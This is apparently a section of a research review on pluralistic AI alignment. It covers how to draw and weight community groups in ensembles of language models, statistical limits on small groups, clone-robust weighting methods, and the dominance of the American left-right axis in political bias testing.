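For each method, the researchers trained one adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without changing the model itself, on IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite 4.1. Each adapter learned to write replies for the ten largest groups under its method, with the group's name in the prompt.

They measured recognisability by training a simple classifier to predict which of the ten groups a generated reply was for. Guessing would score about 0.10. They measured closeness to real writing with MAUVE, a score that compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones. In the table, overlap with subreddits is 0 if a grouping is unrelated to the subreddits and 1 if it is identical to them.

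| Grouping method | Groups | Overlap with subreddits | Recognisability | Closeness to real writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subreddit | 112 | n/a | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| Shared subreddits | 100 | 0.586 | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Shared subreddits and text | 100 | 0.522 | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Replies | 100 | 0.327 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| Text | 80 | 0.319 | 0.132 | 0.205 |

The method changes who is grouped together. On a stricter measure of overlap that corrects for chance matches, even the method closest to the subreddit groups scored 0.251 out of 1, and text scored 0.100. The text groups include everyone, while the hundred groups based on shared subreddits contain about 128,000 people, judging by the average group sizes, so more than half of the users were in small groups that the researchers set aside.

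The methods rank in exactly opposite orders in the two right-hand columns. The more closely a method follows the subreddits, the easier it is to tell which group the model is writing for, but the less the replies as a whole resemble real ones. Ghaffari and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between identifiability and similarity to real text.

One explanation is that members of a community write like everybody else most of the time. A model that sounds unmistakably like a transport forum may be exaggerating what makes the forum distinctive. Wu and Bodhwani warn about a similar error, in which a model reacts strongly to a group's name and overstates differences that the group's members don't show. Distinctive comments help an ensemble that summarises a range of views, because six interchangeable comments add nothing. But in an ensemble that estimates how common each view is, exaggeration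 pushes the estimate away from what members think.

But the closeness score doesn't show which method represents a community more faithfully, because the researchers calculated it once per method, with all ten groups mixed together. It therefore measures similarity to Reddit replies in general, and a model that ignored the group's name could do well. An adapter trained on everything, with no groups, scored 0.239, higher than any of the five methods, although its score rests on 200 replies, compared with 2,000 for each method. The researchers also measured realism by testing how well each adapter predicted real held-out replies, and on that test the subreddit adapter did best and the text adapter did worst.

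The recognisability score also has a weakness, because subreddits have topics and each reply responds to a post. A classifier may easily identify a reply about trains without capturing anything about what train enthusiasts value. Part of the gap between 0.262 and 0.132 probably comes from how neatly the groups divide by topic.

The experiment also covers only one subject area and one small model, and it gives one score per method with no margin of error. Because each method was restricted to its ten largest groups, the five adapters learned from different people, so the scores reflect the choice of training text as well as the boundary rule. The measures all concern wording, topic and emotional tone, and none compares the generated replies with what members believe. The experiment therefore shows that the boundary rule changes how a community model writes, but it doesn't test whether the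 rule changes the opinions the model expresses.

### When a cluster isn't a community

Four of the five methods in that experiment, like the vote groups in Polis, produce latent groups, which come from the data and have no name until someone names them. According to Wu and Bodhwani, such a group can predict people's preferences well without matching any stable value, community or social group, so a builder can't judge the groups by prediction alone.

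For example, suppose the residents of Ruth's city are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (keep the cars) to 1 (ban them all). An algorithm told to find two groups will cut the scale in the middle, giving groups with average positions of 0.25 and 0.75. Group membership then explains three quarters of the variance in opinion, an excellent result by the usual standards. Yet the city has no distinct camps, and nobody in it would recognise themselves as a member of one. Two neighbours at 0.49 and 0.51 agree about almost everything but are in different groups, while the one at 0.49 shares a group with someone at 0.01.

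Wu and Bodhwani suggest several checks. The first is to rerun the grouping on random samples of the same people and see whether the same ones stay together. This catches groups that depend on who happened to take part, but not the problem in Ruth's city, where the cut would stay near the middle in every sample. The result also depends on what the builder varies. Gelauff found that changing the random starting point of the Polis calculation left the groups exactly the same in 97.8% of 180 conversations, but dropping the step that starts from the previous result changed the number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations.

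A harder check is whether the groups predict answers to new questions. Opponents of the car-free street may share an outlook if they also tend to agree about schools and policing, but if they agree about nothing else, all they share is a position on the street. The builder can also check whether a group predicts answers better than simpler facts do. If car ownership predicts them just as well, the group could be defined by car ownership instead. If two or three earlier answers from the same person predict them just as well, the group adds little.

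None of these tests shows that a group's name is right. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking the interpretation with people instead of relying on how well the groups separate numerically. The member check described earlier would also work here if the builder showed Ruth a description of her group as well. Systems that don't need named groups can skip this step, but presenting a comment as the view of motorists is a claim about real people.

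Failing the last check is not always a reason to discard a group. People may share interests or arguments before anyone has named them, and a list of only named groups would leave them out. It would be reasonable to keep such a group, provided the system describes it as a pattern in the answers and not as a community with a voice.

### What a list of categories rules out

Suppose a builder passes all these tests and has good models of motorists, cyclists and shopkeepers for the debate about the street. Ruth cares about the bus stop and having somewhere to sit down. The builder can ask her which group she belongs to, how strongly she agrees with it and whether the model represents it fairly, but none of her answers will add the bus stop to the list of issues.

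Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, uses the term "ontological flattening" for turning a contested, context-dependent idea into a fixed category that people treat as neutral and find hard to challenge. He argues that if the labels come first, later participation can only fill in values for them. In an ensemble, this means that the list of groups determines, before any views are recorded, which disagreements the system can express. If motorists and cyclists each have a model, a dispute between the two groups appears as two conflicting comments, but a dispute among motorists becomes variation in the training text of one model, which may average it away.

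This can happen even when participants help choose the categories, as one of Mushkani's own projects shows. In that project, on public spaces, community organisations proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of images on these criteria, and the researchers used majority votes to turn the comparisons into training data. Participants often answered that neither image was better, which could mean that they were indifferent, saw a balanced trade-off, or couldn't see enough in a picture to judge. A method that learns from a preferred and a rejected image can't distinguish these meanings.

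He offers this as an illustration, not proof, and his three cases all come from his own urban research. He also accepts that every AI system needs categories, so using them isn't objectionable in itself. In his view, simplifying is acceptable when the system has a limited scope, the builder explains the categories and records alternatives and dissent, and the people affected can get the categories revised.

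Grouping by votes answers part of the objection, because Polis participants can add statements and so introduce disagreements that the organiser didn't expect. Ruth could add a statement about bus stops, but the organiser could reject it. Across 112 of the conversations that Gelauff studied, organisers rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted.

A designer can do several things with little effort. Mushkani recommends publishing the reasons for the categories, listing the alternatives considered, and keeping a log of the categories that people contest and how the designer responded. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, propose using social categories sparingly, only where the context calls for them, and in a form that can change when people say that the system misrepresents them. They propose that a system record why it brought in a perspective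 and what it assumed, and that it use protected characteristics, such as religion, only if they are relevant and the user has stated them, rather than guessing them. They also suggest asking how a population came to be defined before asking what it believes.

The comparison by Ghaffari and colleagues suggests also building the groups from the same data with two or three different rules, then putting the same questions to each version of the ensemble. If the answer about the car-free street depends on whether motorists are defined as people who say they drive or as people who reply to one another, the builder should tell the city which rule produced the answer.

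## How fine should the groups be, and what happens to a group's influence when it is split?

A boundary rule determines who belongs to a group, but not how many groups to draw. Ruth's city could have one community model for everyone who uses public transport, or separate models for bus passengers, rail commuters and wheelchair users. The choice affects how accurately each model can represent its members and, if every group has equal weight, how much each side of an argument counts.

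### How much a group's name tells you

Existing systems group people by continent, nation, party or subreddit, and a builder could also group them by religion or generation. One way to compare these groupings is by how much of a population's disagreement is between groups rather than within them.

Suppose 60% of one party and 40% of an equally large rival support a policy. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance of all the answers is 0.25 and the variance of the two party averages is 0.01. Party accounts for 4% of the variation, and the other 96% is disagreement within parties. Knowing a voter's party lets you guess their answer correctly 60% of the time, instead of 50%. Even if support is 80% in one party and 20% in the other, party accounts for only 36% of the variation.

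Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings that show both kinds of difference. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They estimated that, on average, men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

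People inside each group also disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For toxicity, it was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. If politics explained most of the disagreement, raters with the same politics would have agreed much more. Some of the disagreement is noise, because two people who feel the same way may pick different points on a five-point scale. But a builder can't assume that a "conservative" model represents most conservatives' views on whether an answer is toxic.

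Which label matters also depends on the question. Ali and colleagues tested whether gender, age, political orientation and ethnicity predicted ratings of the five qualities, and found a clear effect in seven of the 20 combinations. Political orientation predicted ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness but not of toxicity. Lin and Wei found a similar pattern when predicting individual survey respondents' answers. Religion was informative on questions about citizenship, and social status on questions about the role of government. A profile that combined all of a person's identities did best throughout. So dividing a pool by religion may suit some questions but be close to arbitrary for others.

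Nations are convenient units because good surveys exist for many of them. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may reproduce a country's supposed dominant norm and miss disagreement within it. They add that religious and linguistic communities cross borders, so country, language and values can't stand in for one another.

The easiest way to make a model speak for any of these groups is sociodemographic prompting, in which the builder names the group in the prompt and relies on the model's existing associations with it. Wu and Bodhwani consider a label alone weak evidence of what a group's members think, because it identifies the group without showing what its members prefer. Recorded judgments are better evidence. A value profile, a short description of a person's values, falls in between because someone has to infer it from that person's judgments. Wu and Bodhwani call for researchers to compare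 these options on the same questions with similar training budgets, which would show how much stated values add to labels.

### What finer groups cost

If labels predict so little, a builder may want to combine them, for instance by separating young religious women from older secular men. Each added attribute leaves fewer people in each group. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a percentage is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n). Here is what happens to a survey of 1,500 people, if every division produces groups of equal size:

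| Division | Groups | People in each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,500 | ±2.5 points |
| Two genders | 2 | 750 | ±3.6 points |
| Also five age bands | 10 | 150 | ±8 points |
| Also four religions | 40 | 37 or 38 | ±16 points |
| Also three levels of education | 120 | 12 or 13 | ±28 points |

The formula is only approximate for groups of a dozen people, but the problem remains. Two of the 120 groups would have to differ by about 39 points before we could tell them apart. Getting every group to ±10 points would take about 11,500 respondents, and ±2.5 points would take about 180,000. Real surveys do worse because a small religion makes up less than a quarter of the sample.

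The small groups will also appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that exactly half of the members in each of the 120 groups support the policy. In a sample of 12, chance alone produces a split of 9 to 3 or wider about 15% of the time. Seventeen or eighteen groups would therefore seem to have a strong majority view, and a builder looking for distinctive communities would pick those first. Small samples can also miss a view entirely. If one member in ten holds it, a sample of 12 will include nobody who does 28% of the time.

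Statisticians reduce these errors by partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the estimate for a larger one. Suppose 9 of 12 people in a group (75%) support a policy, while the wider population is evenly split. If the builder gives the population the weight of 36 more people, the estimate becomes (9 + 18) / (12 + 36), or 56%. That is a sensible guess if small groups usually resemble the population around them. But if this group is unusual, pooling hides the difference that a separate model was meant to show. Wu and Bodhwani accept pooling if the builder states its assumptions. They also recommend reporting the size of each group and comparing coarse and fine estimates on the same questions. They consider questions on which the groups agree as important as the rest, because any disagreement a model shows there is an error.

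### How well models predict thousands of communities

CommunityBench, a test that Lin and Wei built from Reddit, measures how well current methods handle very fine groups. Its 12,149 items come from 6,919 subreddits, which is fewer than two per subreddit on average, so it can measure a model's performance across communities but not on any single one.

In the basic task, a model reads a profile of the community, a post, and a set of comments, four on average, and picks the comment that the community preferred. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time, GPT-4o 38.6% and the weakest model 29.6%. Size helped a little, with Qwen2.5 going from 35.3% at 7 billion parameters to 36.8% at 72 billion. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and current ones may do better. The highest achievable score is also unclear, because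 people upvote comments for humor and good timing as well as agreement, and even a regular member might miss many items.

In another task, models predicted the whole distribution of a community's preferences among comments. The best model's ranking of the comments had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the community's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. DeepSeek-R1's predictions were closest to the true distributions, but it ranked the community's favourite comment first only 9.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model could produce this result by spreading its probabilities almost evenly, since a flat guess is never very far from a varied set of distributions. An ensemble with a low average distance from survey results may therefore be poor at predicting the preferences of any of its groups.

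Models were much better at naming the community that had produced a given pattern of votes, and GPT-4o got 84.3% of these items right. But it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the votes and left only the text. It could do well on this task by recognising what a subreddit talks about, without knowing what its members prefer. The recognisability score in the earlier comparison of grouping methods had the same weakness.

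Accuracy was lower for subreddits with fewer subscribers, even though every prompt included a profile of the community. More information did help. Lin and Wei gave the model only the subreddit's basic details, then a summary written by a language model, then raw conversations, and predictions improved at each step. This favours using a community's actual words over labels, but that is harder for the smallest groups, which have the fewest conversations to supply.

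The votes also show how much the members of one community differ. The average entropy, a measure of how widely their preferences are spread, was 1.54, about the same as if three comments were equally popular. Four equally popular comments would score 2. Lin and Wei chose comments of high, middling and low popularity for contrast, so the exact figure partly reflects that selection. Still, this spread fits poorly with their starting point that members of a community largely share values.

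### What coarse groups hide

Coarse groups have plenty of data, but they can hide members who disagree with the majority. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% choose another and 10% choose a third. If a system predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, its error is only 0.1 by total variation distance, a common measure, but it leaves out a view that one member in ten holds.

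Language models already tend to narrow the range of opinion. Ali and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which the preferences of 21 leading models varied far less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. Builders can make this worse when they prepare their data. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, either keeping every rating or using only the majority vote for each answer. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote. The experiment didn't measure whether the models represented the raters better, but it does show that a majority vote discards information that training can use.

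A community model's comment is in effect a short summary of a group, and summaries lose rare views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each test question and asked participants whether theirs was a minority view. Every model represented the self-described minority opinions less well than other opinions. The researchers attributed the gap on a question about tariffs to the small number of minority responses.

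Political philosophers call people such as women or dissenting believers in a religious minority "minorities within minorities". When a state deals with the minority as a unit, it protects the group from the majority, but it also strengthens the group's leaders against its own dissenters. The same can happen in an ensemble. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10% of a country and a fifth of its members reject its official teaching on divorce. These dissenters are 2% of the population, or about 30 people in a survey of 1,500. A single national model will probably not reflect their view. A community model trained on the group's official publications will not reflect it either, and will also supply the base model with the opposite view as their community's.

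Separate models for the dissenters would help, but dissenters also disagree among themselves, so the builder would soon be modeling groups of a dozen people. It would also be unfair to show a small group's internal disagreements while presenting the majority as united, because the small group would look weaker than it is. A fairer rule would have every community model, whatever the size of its group, describe the main disagreement among its members. This creates no new groups and doesn't change any group's weight.

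Hidden dissent is the harder of the two errors to detect. A builder can calculate the margin of error for a small group, but if the training text contains only the majority's writing, nothing in the data shows that anyone is missing.

### Splitting a group changes the average

Adding groups also changes how much each group counts. Suppose three equally weighted groups support a policy at rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The average is 0.53. The builder then divides the first group into two halves that think alike, perhaps because the data happened to come in two parts, and gives each half the same weight as the other groups. The average rises to 0.625, although nobody's views have changed, because the first group's share of the total weight has gone from a third to a half.

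In general, if k groups have support rates that add up to S, and the builder splits a group with support p into s like-minded parts, the new average is

(S + (s − 1)p) / (k + s − 1)

As s grows, the average approaches p. Splitting the first group into three parts gives an average of 0.68, and splitting it into ten gives 0.81. The direction of the change depends on which group the builder splits. If the builder instead splits the group with 0.2 support into two parts, the average is 0.45, so the same opinions can produce a clear yes or a narrow no.

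Merging groups can have the same effect as splitting them. If the builder keeps the first group whole and merges the other two, their joint support is 0.35, and the average of 0.9 and 0.35 is again 0.625. A list can therefore favour one side without duplicating anything, by dividing that side finely and its opponents coarsely. This can happen unintentionally. Under equal weights, a pool that combines six models of American political text with one model per continent gives American politics six votes and Africa one.

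The summarising mode has no formula, but splitting a group can have the same effect. Suppose the cyclists' model favours closing Ruth's main street to cars, the shopkeepers' model is undecided and the motorists' model is against. A fair summary would say that opinion is divided. If the builder splits the cyclists into commuters and weekend riders, the base model reads four comments, two of them in favour. It may now write that many residents support the closure, and it has twice as much text to draw on for that side. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that the extra comment matters, since its models did worse on views that few people had expressed. A builder could measure the effect by training two models on random halves of one community's text and checking how much more of the summary that community then gets.

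### When population weights help

Weighting each group by its share of the population removes the effect in the simplest case. If the three groups make up 20%, 50% and 30% of the population, the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.49. If the builder splits the first group in half, each half gets a weight of 0.1 and the average is still 0.49. This is true even if the halves disagree, because the group's original average was already the weighted average of its parts.

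This works only if the groups form a partition, in which everyone belongs to exactly one group. Overlaps like Ruth's three memberships can distort the result. Suppose a town of 100 people has 40 cyclists and 40 members of an environmental group, with 30 people in both. The two groups then contain 50 people, and the other 50 residents are motorists. If 90% of the first 50 and 20% of the motorists support closing the street, true support is 55%. Weighting each group by its membership gives (40 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.2) / 130, or 63%, because 30 people count twice.

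The builder could partition the overlapping groups into people who are only cyclists, only environmentalists, or both. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each group added. Ten groups allow 1,024 combinations, so the survey of 1,500 would have one or two people in each on average. Alternatively, someone in two groups could count half in each. That keeps the groups large, but the builder has to know everyone's memberships, and each community model has to learn from its members in the same proportions. Text from Reddit or newspapers rarely allows either.

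Population weights also suit only some purposes. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written feedback on proposed United States regulations, uses a pool of personas that includes an individual citizen, a labour organisation and a law firm. Its main results weight the personas equally, as the simplest baseline. Weighting them by their share of real commenters would give the individual about 60% of the total and amplify claims written as citizen testimony. That would be reasonable if the goal were to reproduce who writes to regulators, but a regulator looking for arguments it had missed would learn less from the rarer personas. The benchmark also considers fixing the number of claims per persona, so that the law firm doesn't outweigh the labour organisation by producing more arguments. The claims of each persona are public, so others can apply different weights.

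Wu and Bodhwani likewise distinguish between estimating how common views are, protecting minorities and helping the worst-served group, and say that each goal can justify different weights. To estimate how common views are, a builder needs non-overlapping groups that cover the population, and each group's share of it. If the goal is a range of arguments, a small group can get as much space as a large one, but the builder then has to guard against duplicates.

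### Clones in voting theory

Voting theorists have studied duplicates for decades, mostly duplicate candidates. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) begins with the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. A Democrat won with 116,677 votes. Two Republicans, one of them running as an independent after losing the primary, received 95,519 and 86,923 votes, together far more than the winner.

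Nicolaus Tideman formally defined the problem in 1987. Candidates in a set are clones if no voter ranks anyone outside the set between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes whether some member of the set wins or whether any given candidate outside it wins. Simple plurality voting fails this test, but single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidates and transfers their votes to the voters' next choices, satisfies it.

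*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to explain why this matters for AI. In a group of friends, 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, 26% each, and the Indian restaurant wins. Two answers from a chatbot are often as similar as the two floors, so the same thing can happen when people vote on answers.

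In this example, splitting an option hurts it because its supporters divide their votes. In an ensemble with equal weights, splitting a group helps it because each part gets a full vote. The effects differ because a community in an ensemble is a voter, while the restaurant is an option. Voting theory has a separate property for duplicate voters, called false-name-proofness, which a rule has if nobody can benefit by taking part under several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues describe it as relevant to votes held over the internet but not to a meeting where people raise their hands. A pool with equal weights lacks this property, since a group that registers twice counts twice.

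Using the median instead of the average doesn't solve this. Conitzer and colleagues recommend the median for a different problem, where a rater exaggerates to pull the average their way. With ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the first rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. Splitting a group can still change the median. The median of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 is 0.5, but it rises to 0.7 if the first group splits into two groups that are both at 0.9. In this case the median moves further than the average did.

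### What the clone-robust alignment results prove

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) applies independence of clones to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm learns a reward function that scores each answer. The clones here are near-duplicate answers.

A model rarely writes the same answer twice, so Procaccia and colleagues needed a definition that covers approximate copies. They represent each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together. An algorithm is robust to approximate clones if, for any δ, however small, adding a new answer x′ close enough to an existing answer x gives the two nearly the same score and changes no existing answer's score by more than δ.

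Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method fails this test. It fits the scores that best explain the comparisons, which ranks the answers by how often each one wins against all the others. If one answer has many copies, beating it counts many times. Their alternative weights each answer by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. Copies lie close together, so they divide the space around them. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted method is robust, assuming that every person gives similar scores to similar answers. The definition also assumes that the comparisons reflect how often the population would prefer each answer to each other one.

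In their worked example, three answers lie at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth answer is added very near the last corner, the original three weights become 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the new answer gets 0.395. The two similar answers now have 0.42 between them, not much more than the 0.375 that one had before, but almost all of it goes to the new answer.

They also ran an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average score at first, but art did after the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the weighted method, adding the near-copies hardly changed the scores. Procaccia and colleagues say this illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is in real training data.

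None of these theorems covers duplicate groups. In the definition, the set of answers grows while the people judging them stay the same, but a builder who splits a community changes who is judging. The theorems apply only by analogy, in that a method that counts near-copies separately lets whoever makes the copies influence the result.

### Giving similar groups less weight

Later work by Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, comes closer to the case of groups. They proposed that similar items of any kind should share their weight. One of their examples is the political questions in a voting advice application, a tool that matches voters with parties. If it asks five questions about migration and one about taxes, migration will dominate the match unless similar questions share weight.

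Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extended this to any set of items with a measure of distance between them. Their main example is a news feed that someone floods with variations of one post. If a feed with |S| posts gives each the same chance of appearing, an attacker who adds ℓ similar posts gets a share of ℓ / (|S| + ℓ), which approaches 1 as ℓ grows. Their method connects posts that are closer than a threshold and treats posts with exactly the same connections as one class. It gives every class equal weight and divides that weight among the posts in the class. It then averages the result over many thresholds, so that no single threshold decides what counts as a copy.

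The mathematics also works for items other than posts, so a builder could use communities. Suppose a group with 0.85 support splits into halves with slightly different views, 0.9 and 0.8, alongside groups at 0.5 and 0.2. Let the distance between two groups be the difference in their support, and average the weights over thresholds from 0 to 0.3. Below 0.1, all four groups are separate and each has a weight of 1/4. From 0.1 upwards, the two halves form one class and get 1/6 each, while the other groups get 1/3 each. On average, the halves get 0.19 each and the other groups 0.31 each. These weights give an overall support of 0.54, compared with 0.60 under equal weights and 0.52 before the split.

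Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on what an attacker can gain from copies, however many there are. The limit is weak unless the copies are very close. With three existing groups and thresholds averaged evenly up to a maximum, the extra gain is at most 18 percentage points if the copies differ by no more than a hundredth of that maximum. If they differ by up to a tenth of it, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. The actual gain can be much smaller, as the example shows, but two halves of a real community will rarely be as alike as two versions of the same post.

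A harder question is whether similar groups should lose weight at all. If a campaign posts the same message from a thousand accounts, discounting the copies corrects a deception. But merging a million nurses with a million teachers because they agree understates how common their view is. Conitzer and colleagues note that democratic voting rules normally treat all voters alike, but they mention a reason to make exceptions when combining feedback for AI: some people's opinions aren't fully independent of others'. That reason doesn't apply to nurses and teachers who reached the same view separately. Sharing weight between similar groups therefore suits a system that presents the range of arguments, while weighting groups by population suits one that estimates how many people hold each view.

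A builder who discounts similar groups also has to choose how to measure the distance between them. A model of Catholics and a model of trade unionists might be near-copies on wages but far apart on abortion, so a fixed distance would misjudge one of the two topics. Berriaud and colleagues don't specify a measure, but say that people should agree on one openly, because it determines what counts as a duplicate.

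## Why does the United States left-right axis dominate, and what does it leave out?

Most existing pools place political groups on a single axis, the American left-right one. The six default models in Modular Pluralism fall on this axis, as do the two partisan models trained on tweets and the Republican and Democratic personas in one of the debate systems. The axis persists because labelled American text is easy to get, American surveys supply many of the tests, and American politics shapes what companies mean by political bias. It carries some information about other countries too, but it groups together parties that voters there regard as opponents and leaves out some conflicts entirely.

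### How far the American pool reaches

Feng and colleagues attributed the ensemble's larger gain on political party (12.8%, against 8.9% on average) to the political text in the default pool. The detailed results in *Modular Pluralism* complicate this explanation. Political ideology, which the labels left, centre and right describe, is a separate attribute in the survey. Its average gain over the strongest baseline was only about 5.8%, compared with 7.9% for sex and 5.7% for education. Party also had more room to improve. ChatGPT alone matched the most common answer of a party's supporters 45.7% of the time, its lowest score on the eight attributes. Party was still the lowest-scoring attribute with the ensemble, at 54.0%.

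The results by country look clearer at first. The reductions in distance from national survey answers, 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria, are relative to the plain base model and averaged over LLaMA2-13B and ChatGPT, each with and without preference training. Splitting them by base model gives a different picture:

| Country | Reduction in distance with LLaMA2-13B | Reduction in distance with ChatGPT |
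|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| France | 20.2% | 26.0% |
| Germany | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| Japan | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| India | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| Argentina | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Nigeria | -2.0% | 20.8% |

With LLaMA2-13B, the American pool helped Western countries and Japan most and did not help Nigeria. With ChatGPT, India and Argentina gained as much as the United States, and Nigeria gained only somewhat less.

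ChatGPT may have learned more about these countries. But some of its gain probably has nothing to do with left or right. A preference-trained model tends to put nearly all its probability on one option. Averaging six answers spreads the probability out, which brings the distribution closer to almost any survey of a divided public. Feng and colleagues found that the ensemble raised the entropy of ChatGPT's answers to the American survey questions from 0.40 to 0.71. A control pool of six copies of the small model, with no community training, would show how much of the gain comes from spreading alone.

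The ensemble's prompt named the country and the plain model's did not, which also complicates the comparison. For Nigeria, LLaMA2-13B without preference training had a distance of 0.274 when plain, 0.260 when the prompt named the country, and 0.296 with the ensemble, so the American comments more than cancelled the benefit of naming the country. For the United States, the three distances were 0.283, 0.268 and 0.217.

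### What adding other cultures did

Feng and colleagues added a single African or Asian model to the political pool and found modest gains for the countries concerned (6.7% and 5.2%). If the African model's gain came on top of Nigeria's original 9.3%, the total would be about 15%, well short of what Americans got from the default pool.

They also compared whole pools, and this comparison is easy to misread. One column covers OpinionQA, the collection of American survey questions. In the main steering test, a higher number on OpinionQA means more correct matches. In the comparison of pools, the arrow beside the column points down, so the numbers are distances and lower is better. With ChatGPT as the base model, the results were:

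| Pool | Distance from US survey answers | Distance from survey answers worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Six political models | 0.346 | 0.316 |
| One model per continent | 0.475 | 0.322 |
| Both together | 0.470 | 0.300 |

Someone who took the middle column for accuracy would conclude that the continental models represent Americans best, when they represent them worst.

In the last row, the mixed pool's distance from the American answers was 36% larger than that of the political pool alone, even though the mixed pool contained all six political comments. To imitate an American group, the base model picks the one comment that fits it best. The most likely explanation is that it often picked a continental comment when a political one would have served better. If so, adding communities can make a system worse for the people it already covered.

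The same comparison for LLaMA2-13B gives a result in the same direction, but its figures are doubtful because the five scores for its political pool match, to four decimal places, those the paper gives elsewhere for the smaller LLaMA2-7B.

The mixed pool improved the worldwide match by 5% but worsened the American match by 36%, so no single pool was best for both. A builder could avoid this tradeoff by choosing a pool for each question based on the country it concerns. None of the three pools was chosen this way.

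### American surveys and American pressure

Like the supply of labelled text, the tests favour an American pool. OpinionQA sorts respondents by party, ideology, religion, race, education, income, region and sex, all within the United States. Adding a good model of Dutch Calvinists does not raise a pool's score on OpinionQA and, as the mixed pool shows, may lower it. The data that companies and researchers collect from the public are similarly skewed. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, list several such efforts, including one that asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow, and another that collected preferences from 1,500 English speakers. They argue that developers align models with a narrow reference group and then present the result as general.

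The American government added pressure of its own in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The second requires models to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order mentions no other ideology, and its examples come from American disputes about race and gender, such as an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. It applies only to federal purchases, and Trump writes in it that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately.

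The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave instructions to the department's contracting officers in May. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, technical documentation, guidance for users and a way to report violations.

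An agency that wants more information can ask for the results of bias tests. OMB's example is a test of "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", a format that suits a country with two main parties. Agencies can also ask vendors to disclose any changes they made to comply with another government's regulations. But OMB expects that agencies will sometimes need benchmarks in several languages, so its approach isn't entirely domestic.

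The practical effect of these rules is uncertain. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum also expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. It could still affect models used outside American agencies, because companies sell much the same models everywhere. Trump said that other countries don't want "woke" models either, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

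The order doesn't clearly rule out an ensemble that includes partisan models. It bars developers from intentionally building in ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A system that lists its community models for users arguably meets that condition better than a single model whose slant nobody has described.

### What the companies test

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each question has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. The topics come from the platforms of the major American parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles. A second model scored each answer for five faults, including presenting an opinion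 as the model's own, covering only one side, and dismissing the user's view. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Strongly worded liberal prompts produced more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

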